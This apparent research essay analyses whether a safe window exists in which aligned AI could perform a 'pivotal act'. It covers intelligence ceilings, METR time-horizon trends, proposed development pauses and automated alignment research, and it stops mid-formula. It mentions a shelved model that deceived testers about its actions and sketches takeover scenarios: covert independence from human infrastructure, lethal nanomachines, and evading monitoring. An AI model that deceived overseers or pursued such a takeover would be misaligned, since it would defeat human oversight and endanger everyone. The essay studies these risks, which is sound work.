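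The shelved model's deception was also relatively easy to detect, because testers could compare its account of its actions with what it had done. An AI that was truthful about its actions but deceptive about its reasons would be harder to catch.

Most importantly for a pivotal act, OpenAI learned that the model was unsatisfactory by building and running it. This is a good way to discover a limit when the model is too weak to do irreparable harm. OpenAI now blocks internal use of its strongest models until they pass alignment tests, but the tests involve running the model. If a project overshot A with an AI above D, it might find out during the test, and by then it might be unable to withdraw the model.

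## How would a ceiling on intelligence move the two limits?

A ceiling on intelligence, C, could reduce the danger from AI, but some ceilings would leave people with AI that is strong enough to ruin the world and too weak to perform a pivotal act. Overshooting the alignable limit, A, is dangerous only because people can build AIs beyond it. If C were below A or only slightly above it, developers could overshoot only slightly or not at all. If C were too low for AI to overpower humanity, nobody would need a pivotal act.

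People mean several things by a ceiling on intelligence. A *physical limit* is the highest capability any system could reach with the matter and energy available. A *stall* is a halt in progress because researchers don't know how to go further, and a new idea could end it. With *diminishing returns*, AI keeps getting smarter, but each gain in intelligence adds less power over the world than the one before.

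### How high is the physical limit?

Yudkowsky thinks the ceiling on intelligence is very high. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he cites a bound on how fast anything can learn. One bit of evidence, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. A perfect learner could therefore pick the right theory out of a million equally likely ones after 20 well-chosen questions, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Human scientists need far more evidence than that, so a mind could be much better at learning than they are. But the bound only concerns how much a mind can learn from its evidence, and even a perfect learner can't find an answer in data that doesn't contain it.

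Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the distance to the limit in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it. Switching to an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing power counts the same as using ten times as many chips.

Forethought's estimate for software starts from the human brain. It puts a lifetime of human learning at about 10²⁴ operations and assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If the two kinds of operation are equally useful, people learn about 100,000 times more efficiently than GPT-6. The brain probably isn't the limit, since evolution searched blindly and people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study. Forethought allows a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for this, which makes 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ in total, and takes the middle of that range, 10¹².

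Chips could become roughly a million times more energy-efficient before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. Solar power on Earth could supply AI with about 300,000 times the energy it used in 2025. Together with the software gains, these increases could raise effective compute by a factor of about 10²³, or 10³² if people captured all of the Sun's energy output.

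Forethought calls this a rough note, and the range for software alone covers a factor of a million. Still, even if the total of 10²³ were a billion times too high, effective compute could grow by a factor of 10¹⁴. Nobody knows what an AI could do with 10²³ times as much effective compute, and Forethought adds that progress could slow long before it got near the limit. Physics probably doesn't put C close to the human level, but something else might.

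### Could progress stall first?

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive AI. In one, a *technical plateau*, the science proves too hard for anyone ever to build an AI powerful enough to threaten human survival, so C stays below the danger threshold, D. They note that this would require very little of us, since nobody would have to align or ban anything.

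One argument for a plateau is that superintelligence may not be a coherent idea. Intelligence consists of many abilities, and they may not add up to one quantity that an AI could have more of. Cappelen and colleagues mention Bostrom's reply, which is to imagine a mind that thinks the same thoughts as a human, but a trillion times faster. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies with an analogy from a joke paper proving that no machine can be larger than a human. Size isn't one quantity either, since a snake can be longer than a person and much thinner. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

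Other arguments concern current methods. Sceptics say that large language models won't learn to plan however large they get, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues think these points may matter more to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years, the period they consider. Even for the near term, the objection about planning has become less convincing since OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes question.

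A stall also seems less likely if AI can do the research that improves AI. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that such self-improvement could go on without limit. They point to *scaling laws*, regular relationships between a model's performance and the data and computing used to train it. If these set a hard limit on what a given amount of hardware can do, an AI can't keep improving itself by rewriting its own code. It would have to acquire more machines, which is slower and easier to notice. Forethought's estimate for software implies that this limit, if it exists, is still a long way off.

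Even Yudkowsky and Soares allow that current techniques may stall and give humanity a respite, in *But won’t we run out of data*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But the page argues that the old pattern of "AI winters" is over. Those came when public funders lost patience with a field that produced little, and AI now earns enough to attract private money.

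A stall in progress guarantees only a delay. If progress stops at a harmless level and starts again twenty years later, the danger returns. What people could do with those years depends on how fast alignment research moves in the meantime.

### Does more intelligence keep bringing more power?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they deny that its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, has to increase as well. They point out that people gained their power through knowledge and tools, with brains much like those of their distant ancestors. They see AI as another tool, so they compare advanced AI with people assisted by AI, and expect few real-world tasks in which it would do much better than those people.

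They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in both tasks is *irreducible*, meaning that it comes from chance and no amount of intelligence would remove it, and that the best humans are already close to that limit.

Barak and Edelman make a similar argument about long-term strategy. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the present a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days of good forecasts, and a million times more precisely adds about twenty. Past some point, even the best forecaster does no better than someone quoting the long-run average. They expect companies and countries to behave like this, so an AI would gain much more from its intelligence as an engineer than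 as a chief executive.

Its evidence includes the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it and earned three times as much as the doctors. If raw intelligence were the key to running large organisations, one would expect their leaders to come from the top 0.1%. This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns differences between people. The best chief executives may rely on skills that the army didn't test, and an AI might have those skills too.

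A good plan also doesn't have to predict everything. A pilot can land in gusty wind by correcting for each gust as it comes. An AI that reacts faster than its opponents, or that removes their ability to surprise it, could stay in control of events it couldn't have predicted. A reader of the essay raised the related objection that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, so the argument has to cover every possible strategy.

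AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible, but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. In 1980, people would have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters. In 2010 they would have named individual "superforecasters", the small group of amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock found to be unusually accurate, and in 2020 teams of superforecasters. Evolution also didn't select people for winning forecasting contests, so the best human record so far doesn't show where the limit is.

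Both predictions can now be partly checked. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly matches a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI forecasting bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the humans won. The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. On a different set of questions, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several AI systems were level with superforecasters. The results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, though the human forecasts date from 2024.

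So far the scores match what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but they would look the same if AI were passing the human level on its way up. If there is a ceiling, the gap should stay near zero for several more seasons. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which describes a way to train language models as forecasters, says that social systems have a ceiling to predictability but that nobody yet knows where it is.

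The idea of a human-level limit looks weaker for persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues in experiments with almost 77,000 people. Model size mattered less than training for persuasion, which raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, or better prompting, which raised it by up to 27%. Scale therefore seems to have diminishing returns here, but other methods still produced large gains. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had overtaken even skilled people with strong incentives to win. The prediction about self-interest could still hold, because changing someone's opinion on taxes is much easier than getting them to hand over control of a data centre.

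Intelligence could also run into diminishing returns because the physical world is slow. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would produce AI that far surpasses human experts. It expresses more doubt that enough brilliant AI workers could then build radical new technologies within a couple of years, because a shortage of such workers may not be the main constraint on technological progress. If developing a brain scanner takes ten years of experiments, a smarter designer may skip some of them but can't skip them all.

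### Where the ceiling falls

A ceiling's effect on the safe window depends on where the ceiling lies relative to D, A, and the required capability R. Suppose the best human scores 100 on some scale of capability, an AI could disempower humanity at 150, and the easiest pivotal act requires 180.

| C | A | Can an AI disempower humanity? | Can an AI carry out the act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
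| 120 | Any | No | No | Nobody needs the act |
| 160 | Any | Yes | No | Danger, but no AI can end it |
| 200 | 170 | Yes | Yes | Developers can't align any AI strong enough for the act |
| 200 | 200 | Yes | Yes | Safe window from 180 to 200 |

With a ceiling of 120, AI would be better than any person but could never take over. This is the technical plateau, and it is less reassuring than the table suggests. Cappelen and colleagues fear that once millions of AIs at 120 run much of the economy and many weapons systems, they might together be able to do what one AI at 150 could do alone. If so, D for each of them is 120 or lower. Terrorists might also use such an AI to do harm that it would never attempt itself. The paper counts something as a technical plateau only if it rules out destruction by terrorists with AI as well as by rogue AI.

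Under a ceiling of 160, AI could take over but could not perform a pivotal act, so people would have to rely on treaties, on every developer being careful, and on better defences. This looks like the worst case, but a low ceiling also makes better defences much more valuable. If defences improved until a takeover needed a capability of 161, no AI could ever disempower humanity, and the acute risk period would be over for good. Under a ceiling of 1,000, the same improvement would help, but more capable AI would soon be able to overcome it.

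If weaker AIs could help people do that hardening, their work would itself be a pivotal act, and R would no longer be 180. So a low ceiling can lower R, and the second row applies only if nobody can strengthen the defences by those eleven points.

With C at 200 and A at 170, developers can build an AI for the act but can't align it with the confidence they require. This is close to the situation Yudkowsky fears, except that he expects AI to go far beyond 200. Knowing about the ceiling would help a little, because the developers would know how far any AI could exceed the level their methods can align.

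In the last row, the alignment methods work on every AI that anyone can build. A project that aims for 185 and accidentally builds the strongest possible AI can still align it. The pivotal act may still be necessary, because a careless developer could build a misaligned AI above 150.

The window runs from R, the capability a pivotal act needs, up to either A, the highest capability that developers can reliably align, or C, the ceiling on intelligence, whichever is lower. If R stays the same, a ceiling never widens the window. For example, if R is 180 and A is 250, a ceiling of 200 would cut the window from 70 points to 20. It would also rule out every AI that developers couldn't align.

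### A ceiling far above human level

Now suppose C is 1,000 and developers can align AIs up to 250. Whether a safe window exists depends on what the pivotal act does about the AIs that people could build later.

Some acts have to withstand those AIs. A permanent defence system, for example, has to protect the world from whatever AIs other people go on to build. If it needs 90% of the capability of the strongest attacker, then R is 0.9C or 180, whichever is higher. Under a ceiling of 200, R is 180 and the defenders can build a system that will last. Under a ceiling of 1,000, R is 900 and the window closes, because A is only 250. Upgrading a weaker system as the attackers improve, as in Barak's picture of defence, would still require raising A to 900.

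Other acts stop anyone from building stronger AIs. A worldwide shutdown of AI chip production keeps an AI of capability 1,000 from existing, so nobody has to defeat it. Unless better algorithms make the shutdown harder to enforce, R can stay at 180 however high the physical ceiling is, and the window runs from 180 to 250.

An act of this kind replaces the natural ceiling with an artificial one, and somebody has to decide where to set it and how to keep it there. Cappelen and colleagues discuss this as a *cultural plateau*, in which humanity bans research that would make AI more capable. A ban could allow current systems and forbid anything more powerful, but the line between them would be fuzzy. Banning machine learning altogether would be clearer, and outlawing programming languages clearer still, though that would obviously do enormous harm. To protect humanity for thousands of years, as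 their survival story requires, the ban would also have to hold against everyone who stood to gain by breaking it. A pivotal act is less demanding if it only has to hold until people have learned to align stronger AIs.

A higher ceiling doesn't raise A, because developers don't get better at aligning AI just because more capable AI is physically possible. Each point of ceiling above A therefore adds a point of capability that nobody can safely build. If A is 250 and the ceiling is 200, developers can align any AI they could build, so misjudging its capability isn't dangerous. If the ceiling is 1,000, there are 750 points of capability above what they can align.

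The same goes for methods that don't depend on alignment. Cappelen and colleagues argue that arbitrarily powerful AI would need arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make anything. A known ceiling would give engineers a finite level of reliability to aim for. AI Futures Project likewise expects monitoring and other controls to work while AI is close to human level, but not once it is far beyond. It compares them to ordinary internet security, which works against petty criminals but wouldn't stop a determined intelligence agency.

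### Is the world easier to destroy than to save?

Diminishing returns also affect the window by moving R and D themselves. To see how, we can distinguish an AI's capability from the power it gives. Suppose the best human has a capability of 100 and a power of 100, taking over requires a power of 150, and the pivotal act requires 180. If power rises in proportion to capability, D is 150 and R is 180, as before.

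Now let power level off at some maximum *M* as capability, *c*, increases. A simple curve that does this, and still gives the best human a power of 100, is

power = *Mc* / (*c* + *M* − 100).

| Maximum power, *M* | D | R |
|---|---|---|
| No maximum (power equals capability) | 150 | 180 |
| 200 | 300 | 900 |
| 170 | 525 | Out of reach |
| 140 | Out of reach | Out of reach |

Both thresholds rise, but R rises much more, because the last bit of power takes the most intelligence to gain. When *M* is 200, the gap between them grows from 30 points to 600. Developers can safely experiment with AIs up to 300, which should help alignment research, but to perform the act safely they must be able to align an AI of 900. When *M* is 170, no amount of intelligence brings enough power for the rescue, though it can still bring enough for a takeover. When *M* is 140, AI can do neither, so there is no need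 for a window.

The curve would help humanity if the pivotal act took less power than the takeover. With *M* at 200 and the two requirements swapped, an AI could carry out the act at 300 but couldn't disempower anyone until 900. That would leave a 600-point window in which a pivotal act was possible and AI was passively safe. Diminishing returns therefore magnify any difference between the two tasks, so it matters a great deal which is harder.

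The usual view is that destroying the world is easier than saving it, because only someone trying to save it has to leave it intact, deal with every dangerous project, and make the result last. Unpredictability makes a lasting result especially hard to achieve, since a shutdown that must hold for thirty years will face events nobody could have foreseen. In the catastrophe Yudkowsky sketches in *AGI Ruin*, an AI gets an unwitting helper to assemble its first nanomachines, which spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. That AI hardly needs to predict politics once it is ready to strike.

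But disempowering humanity, which is what D measures, can be harder than killing people. An AI that wants anything after its victory needs electricity, chips and repairs. People provide these at present, so the AI has to replace those people or keep them working for it. Yudkowsky describes an AI that first becomes independent of human infrastructure. It would have to do that in secret or against resistance, and the engineering might be as hard as most proposed pivotal acts. Barak and Edelman imagine a slower takeover, in which an AI might have to build up several companies, win political campaigns in several countries and run laboratories without anyone noticing. The chaos that would upset a thirty-year rescue could also upset this plan.

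Only an AI that didn't care what happened to it, or a person using one, could skip all this. That is a good reason to worry about misuse, but it concerns a lower threshold than D.

An AI carrying out a pivotal act may also have people's help. Destroying something usually takes less skill than building it, but this matters less when other people protect and fund the work. An AI that helps people develop brain scanners or secure their software can use their laboratories, money and legal authority, while a hostile AI has to steal what it needs. If Epoch AI is right that a shortage of brilliant workers may not be the main constraint, this access could help more than a good deal of extra intelligence. The AI loses this advantage if the act overpowers people who object, and it then has to be more careful than a conqueror about the damage it does.

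Destruction for its own sake is therefore almost certainly easier than rescue, and a takeover is probably easier than a rescue by force. It is much less clear whether a takeover is easier than a rescue that most governments support, and diminishing returns might even help that kind of rescue.

### Which ceilings would make a difference?

A ceiling changes the answer only if it falls in quite a narrow range. Suppose C is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 1,000, with D at 150 and R at 180 again. The chance that C falls below D, so that nobody needs the act, is about 6%. The chance that it falls between D and R is about 3%, and the chance that it falls between 180 and 200 is about 2%. That leaves an 89% chance that AI can go beyond 200. These odds come entirely from the made-up scale, but the reasoning is more general. Someone who expects AI to stop between two particular points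 needs a reason, and the closer together the points are, the better the reason has to be.

Ngo used an argument of this form for a different purpose in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. In a later part of the exchange, they discussed how good AI could get at science before it had much general intelligence. Ngo thought it would be surprising if AI's limits fell in the small gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein, since their brains are so similar. Yudkowsky admitted that the gap was somewhat wider than he once thought, since Go programs took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best players. He still found it strange to imagine living for a long time with AIs that could run their own companies but weren't much good at science.

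A stall is the most likely reason for AI to stop in such a gap, because a given decade's methods could stop producing gains at any level of capability. Physical limits are probably much too high to stop AI there, and diminishing returns would set in gradually and at different levels for different tasks.

Hopes for a safe window should therefore rest on whether developers can push A well past 180, and whether the act prevents stronger AIs instead of competing with them, rather than on a natural ceiling. The best argument that no window is needed is that power levels off below what a takeover requires, or that people can raise D faster than AI advances until D passes C. The near tie in forecasting somewhat supports this argument, but AI's victories in persuasion count against it.

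Even if AI capability stopped below D, people would find it hard to know that it had stopped for good, because a permanent ceiling looks the same as a temporary stall or a slow year. A government that mistook a stall for a ceiling would stop preparing when it had the most time to do so.

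## How long would AI development stay inside the window?

A safe window is only useful if the frontier, F, stays inside it long enough for someone to prepare a pivotal act and carry it out. The developers have to notice that their AI is strong enough, test it, build whatever equipment the act requires, and complete the act before anyone builds an AI beyond the alignable limit, A. If that takes two years and AI development crosses the window in one, the plan fails even though the window existed.

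### Width divided by speed

The time that AI development spends in the window equals the width of the window divided by the speed of progress. If capability grows exponentially, the easiest unit for the width is the doubling:

time inside = log₂(A/R) × doubling time.

Estimating this requires a scale of capability on which ratios are meaningful. The best-known candidate is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in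 March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

Suppose that a pivotal act needs an AI with a horizon of 100 hours, and that developers can align AIs with horizons of up to 800 hours. The window then spans three doublings, which AI development crosses in 10.8 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. If developers can align AIs with horizons of up to 3,200 hours, the window spans five doublings and lasts 18 months. Quadrupling the longest horizon that developers can align therefore adds only about seven months.

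METR (2026) reports that in its original data, released in March 2025, the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time during 2025 at a faster 135 days or so.

| Doubling time | Time in an eightfold window | Time in a 32-fold window |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 11 months | 18 months |
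| 135 days (Greenblatt, for 2025) | 13 months | 22 months |
| 7 months (METR, for 2019 to 2025) | 21 months | 35 months |

Eleven months might be enough time to repair a lot of important software with AI labour, but it would be too short to develop a brain scanner that needs ten years of experiments.

The project also loses some of this time before it starts. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model takes at least one to two weeks. That hardly matters in an eleven-month window, but a lack of suitable tests might. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. A project waiting for its AI to reach a 100-hour time horizon could be well inside the window before anyone could tell.

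### What a time horizon leaves out

Nobody has measured R or A in hours, and a time horizon is only a stand-in for the capability that matters. METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and the people it times know little about the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Most real work depends on context and other people. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it.

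Progress on messier work may also be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolated.

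If a pivotal act consists mostly of this kind of work, the frontier will reach R later than METR's trend implies. But the danger threshold, D, may depend more on hacking, which a computer can score and where AI has improved quickly. In that case, slow progress on messy work would delay when AI becomes useful for the act but not when it becomes dangerous.

Equal multiples of time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple. The best models passed that range some time ago, so this complicates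 comparisons with the past more than the calculations above.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, or about a month over a window in which the time horizon grows eightfold. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months of progress. A forecaster could therefore be roughly right about the window's length but four months off about when it opens.

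### If progress speeds up

Dividing width by speed also assumes a constant speed, but AI may now be increasing it. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

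A modest acceleration would considerably shorten the time AI development spends inside the window. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The frontier then crosses an eightfold window in 8.8 months, compared with 10.8 at a steady pace, and a 32-fold window in 12.1 months, compared with 18. The total time never exceeds 18 months, however many doublings follow. Accelerating progress would therefore cross a window of any width in the time steady progress takes to cross a 32-fold one, unless it met a physical limit or a shortage first.

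Computing power is the resource most likely to run short. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings strongly support the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately support the claim that progress will then keep accelerating. Extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without causing a shortage of computing power for experiments. This rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow progress later.

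In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If the window lies between those two milestones, it could open and close within a year.

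### Near the top of the curve

Progress might instead slow down as it approaches a ceiling, C. A common model of this is an S-shaped *logistic* curve, which looks exponential at first, bends, and levels off. On such a curve, the time inside the window is

doubling time × log₂[A(C − R) / R(C − A)],

where the doubling time is the one from the early, exponential part. If C is far above A, the terms containing C nearly cancel out and the formula is the same as before. As A gets close to C, the time grows without limit.

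Suppose the early doubling time is 3.6 months and the ceiling is 100. Every window in this table spans an eightfold range.

| Window (R to A) | Time inside |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 11 months |
| 5 to 40 | 13 months |
| 10 to 80 | 19 months |
| 12 to 96 | 27 months |

The highest window lasts more than twice as long as the lowest. Most of the extra time comes at the upper end, since the last doubling, from 48 to 96, takes 17 of the 27 months. A delay is useful there because the AIs are about as capable as developers can safely use. If A is at or above the ceiling, the frontier never leaves the window.

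METR has found no sign of this slowdown. It doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data because the left side of such a curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data give very different ceilings. By the time a bend was visible, the frontier would be roughly halfway to the ceiling and might already have passed through the window. Slower progress near the top of the curve might keep AI development inside the window for longer, but a project can't plan on that.

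### Five years, two years or no gap at all

Before anyone had measured a time horizon, people disagreed widely about how long this stage would last. In his 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky estimated that there would be only a few AGI developers for three months to two years. He also guessed that less than five years would pass between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that destroys the world when someone turns it up. Ngo was quite uncertain about the length of this second period.

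The first of those periods ends when too many people have AGI, and the second ends when AGI becomes capable enough. If time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would less than double in three months, grow a hundredfold in two years, and grow a hundred-thousandfold in five. Yudkowsky's upper estimates therefore allow quite a wide window, and his pessimism about pivotal acts doesn't depend on the stage being extremely short.

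Yudkowsky used "turning an AGI up" to mean running it for longer on more chips. This is a problem for the whole calculation, which assumes that capability rises when a company trains a new model. OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes question by running about 10,000 agents at once, so a company can already get much more out of a model by spending more on it. A model that is inside the window on an ordinary budget might be beyond it if someone spent far more. Anyone who had the model, including someone who had stolen it, could then cross the rest of the window in days.

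Yudkowsky also said it wouldn't surprise him if the world ended before self-driving cars went on sale to the mass market. He thought getting permission to sell them could easily take longer than the remaining progress towards dangerous AGI. Any pivotal act that needs approval from regulators, courts or legislatures would face the same delay.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak criticises a plan in which developers build an expert AI scientist, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful agents. He expects these stages to overlap, with "no temporal gap", because AI is good at some things long before others and many competitors in many countries will deploy whatever already works. People may recognise AGI only in retrospect, as economists do with recessions. Barak argues that by the time there is a superhuman safety researcher, AI will already be running things that can do enormous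 harm.

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If two skills are a thousandfold apart and both double every 3.6 months, the slower one reaches any given level three years after the faster one. By the time the slower skill is good enough for an act that needs both, the faster one has had three more years to improve, which is much longer than the frontier takes to cross an eightfold window.

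This is a strong objection to plans that need a period when the AI is ready and nobody has deployed anything dangerous. It is a weaker objection to the idea of a window, because a window can last a year without a clear start or end, and people can do useful work while others are deploying AI.

Barak advises spending a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power on safety at every stage, because some of the groundwork takes too long to leave until later. Cryptographers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data is unaltered, in 1996. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020. If an AI discovered a better defence at the start of an eleven-month window, most of the world might not install it before the window closed.

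Carlsmith doesn't rule out a stage in which AI is both useful and safe, but he worries that we may go through it too fast for it to make a difference. He says this depends on how wide the stage is, how fast AI improves by default, and how well people can slow it down if they try. Of these, only slowing down is a matter of choice, and it became a political question in 2026.

### What waiting would buy

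In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which they say the world lacks. They want the option of a slowdown but don't ask for one now.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that includes a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. A government agency could make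 the wait much longer.

The simplest way to estimate the time gained is to multiply the wait by the number of models it applies to. If companies train one new model per doubling, an eightfold window contains three waits, which total 180 to 270 days. This extends the time inside the window from about 11 months to between 17 and 20 months.

That is too generous, because people continue their research with the previous model during a wait. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days delays progress by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. A 75-day wait therefore delays progress by 15 days if the new model would make research 25% faster, and by 37.5 days if it would make research twice as fast. Three such waits add roughly six weeks to four months. Waiting adds the most time when AI is doing most of the research, which is also when the time is most valuable.

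More detailed modelling gives results of about this size. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the median effect of several kinds of delay.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait before each use | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait before each use | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

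The first row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A rule that covers only "significantly greater" capabilities could gain less time, since a company might improve its models in steps too small to trigger it. Lifland also estimated that delaying a training run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more.

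A delay gives people more time for a pivotal act only if it falls inside the window. If a policy postpones both the opening and the closing of the window by two months, people get two more months to prepare but no more time to act. If the window ran between the two milestones in the table, the longer wait would extend it by roughly one and a half to three months. Carlsmith similarly argues that if people can sustain a slowdown only briefly, they gain more from it once AIs are capable enough to help. But he adds that practice at slowing down earlier might make it easier later, and that people are right to distrust anyone who plans to race until the danger is close and slow down only at the last moment.

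### Rivals who don't wait

So far Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI nobody can stop. Even if all progress halted during each wait, the six waits would add 84 days. Häggström, who thinks the company should stop altogether, objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same.

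Anthropic's reluctance is understandable, because a company that waits alone slows F only until a competitor overtakes it. If the company has a three-month lead and waiting sets it back six months, the frontier slows by at most three months.

A leader that stops inside the window gains a little more time. Suppose the closest rival is nine months behind and moves at the same speed. The rival enters an eightfold window nine months after the leader and takes another 10.8 months to cross it, so the world has almost 20 months from the leader's entry until the rival passes A. This total is the same wherever in the window the leader stops. Stopping near the top gives the leader a stronger AI to work with, but raises the risk of overshooting A, which nobody knows exactly.

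Legislation would bind Anthropic's American competitors but not its Chinese ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports and agrees with Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to slow China down, including chip controls, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for delays of a few months. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown of that length probably requires an agreement with China.

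Theft can also erase a lead suddenly. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself. In the example above, a theft on the day the leader entered the window would cut the 20 months to less than 11.

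## Could AI inside the window widen it?

A delay is more useful if people spend it raising the alignable limit, A, and AI could do much of that work. In *automated alignment research*, developers use AI systems they already trust to do the research needed to trust a more capable system, which then does the research for the next one. If this works, A rises with each generation of AI. It might reach R, the capability a pivotal act needs, even if it starts well below R. If A already exceeds R, the window might widen.

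In their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that people would find it very hard to align arbitrarily capable AI. Ngo was more hopeful partly because he expected AIs to be doing most of the work by then.

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the safety loop, AI that developers can use safely speeds up the research that lets them use stronger AI safely. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or help people restrain it. If AI accelerates capability research while alignment still depends on slow, scarce human labor, Carlsmith expects disaster unless alignment needs little work or people greatly restrain AI development.

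Carlsmith focuses on an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), the alignment researcher Jan Leike's term for AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. It can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so anyone able to build the superintelligence could build the MVP first and use its help. Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for humans alone to align a superintelligence, but now thinks that was the wrong question. People could keep supervising an alignment MVP and checking its work.

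### How far could A climb?

Suppose A is 100 and R is 180. Research by the first generation of AI raises A by 20 points, and each later generation adds *r* times as much as the one before. After *n* generations,

A = 100 + 20(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*).

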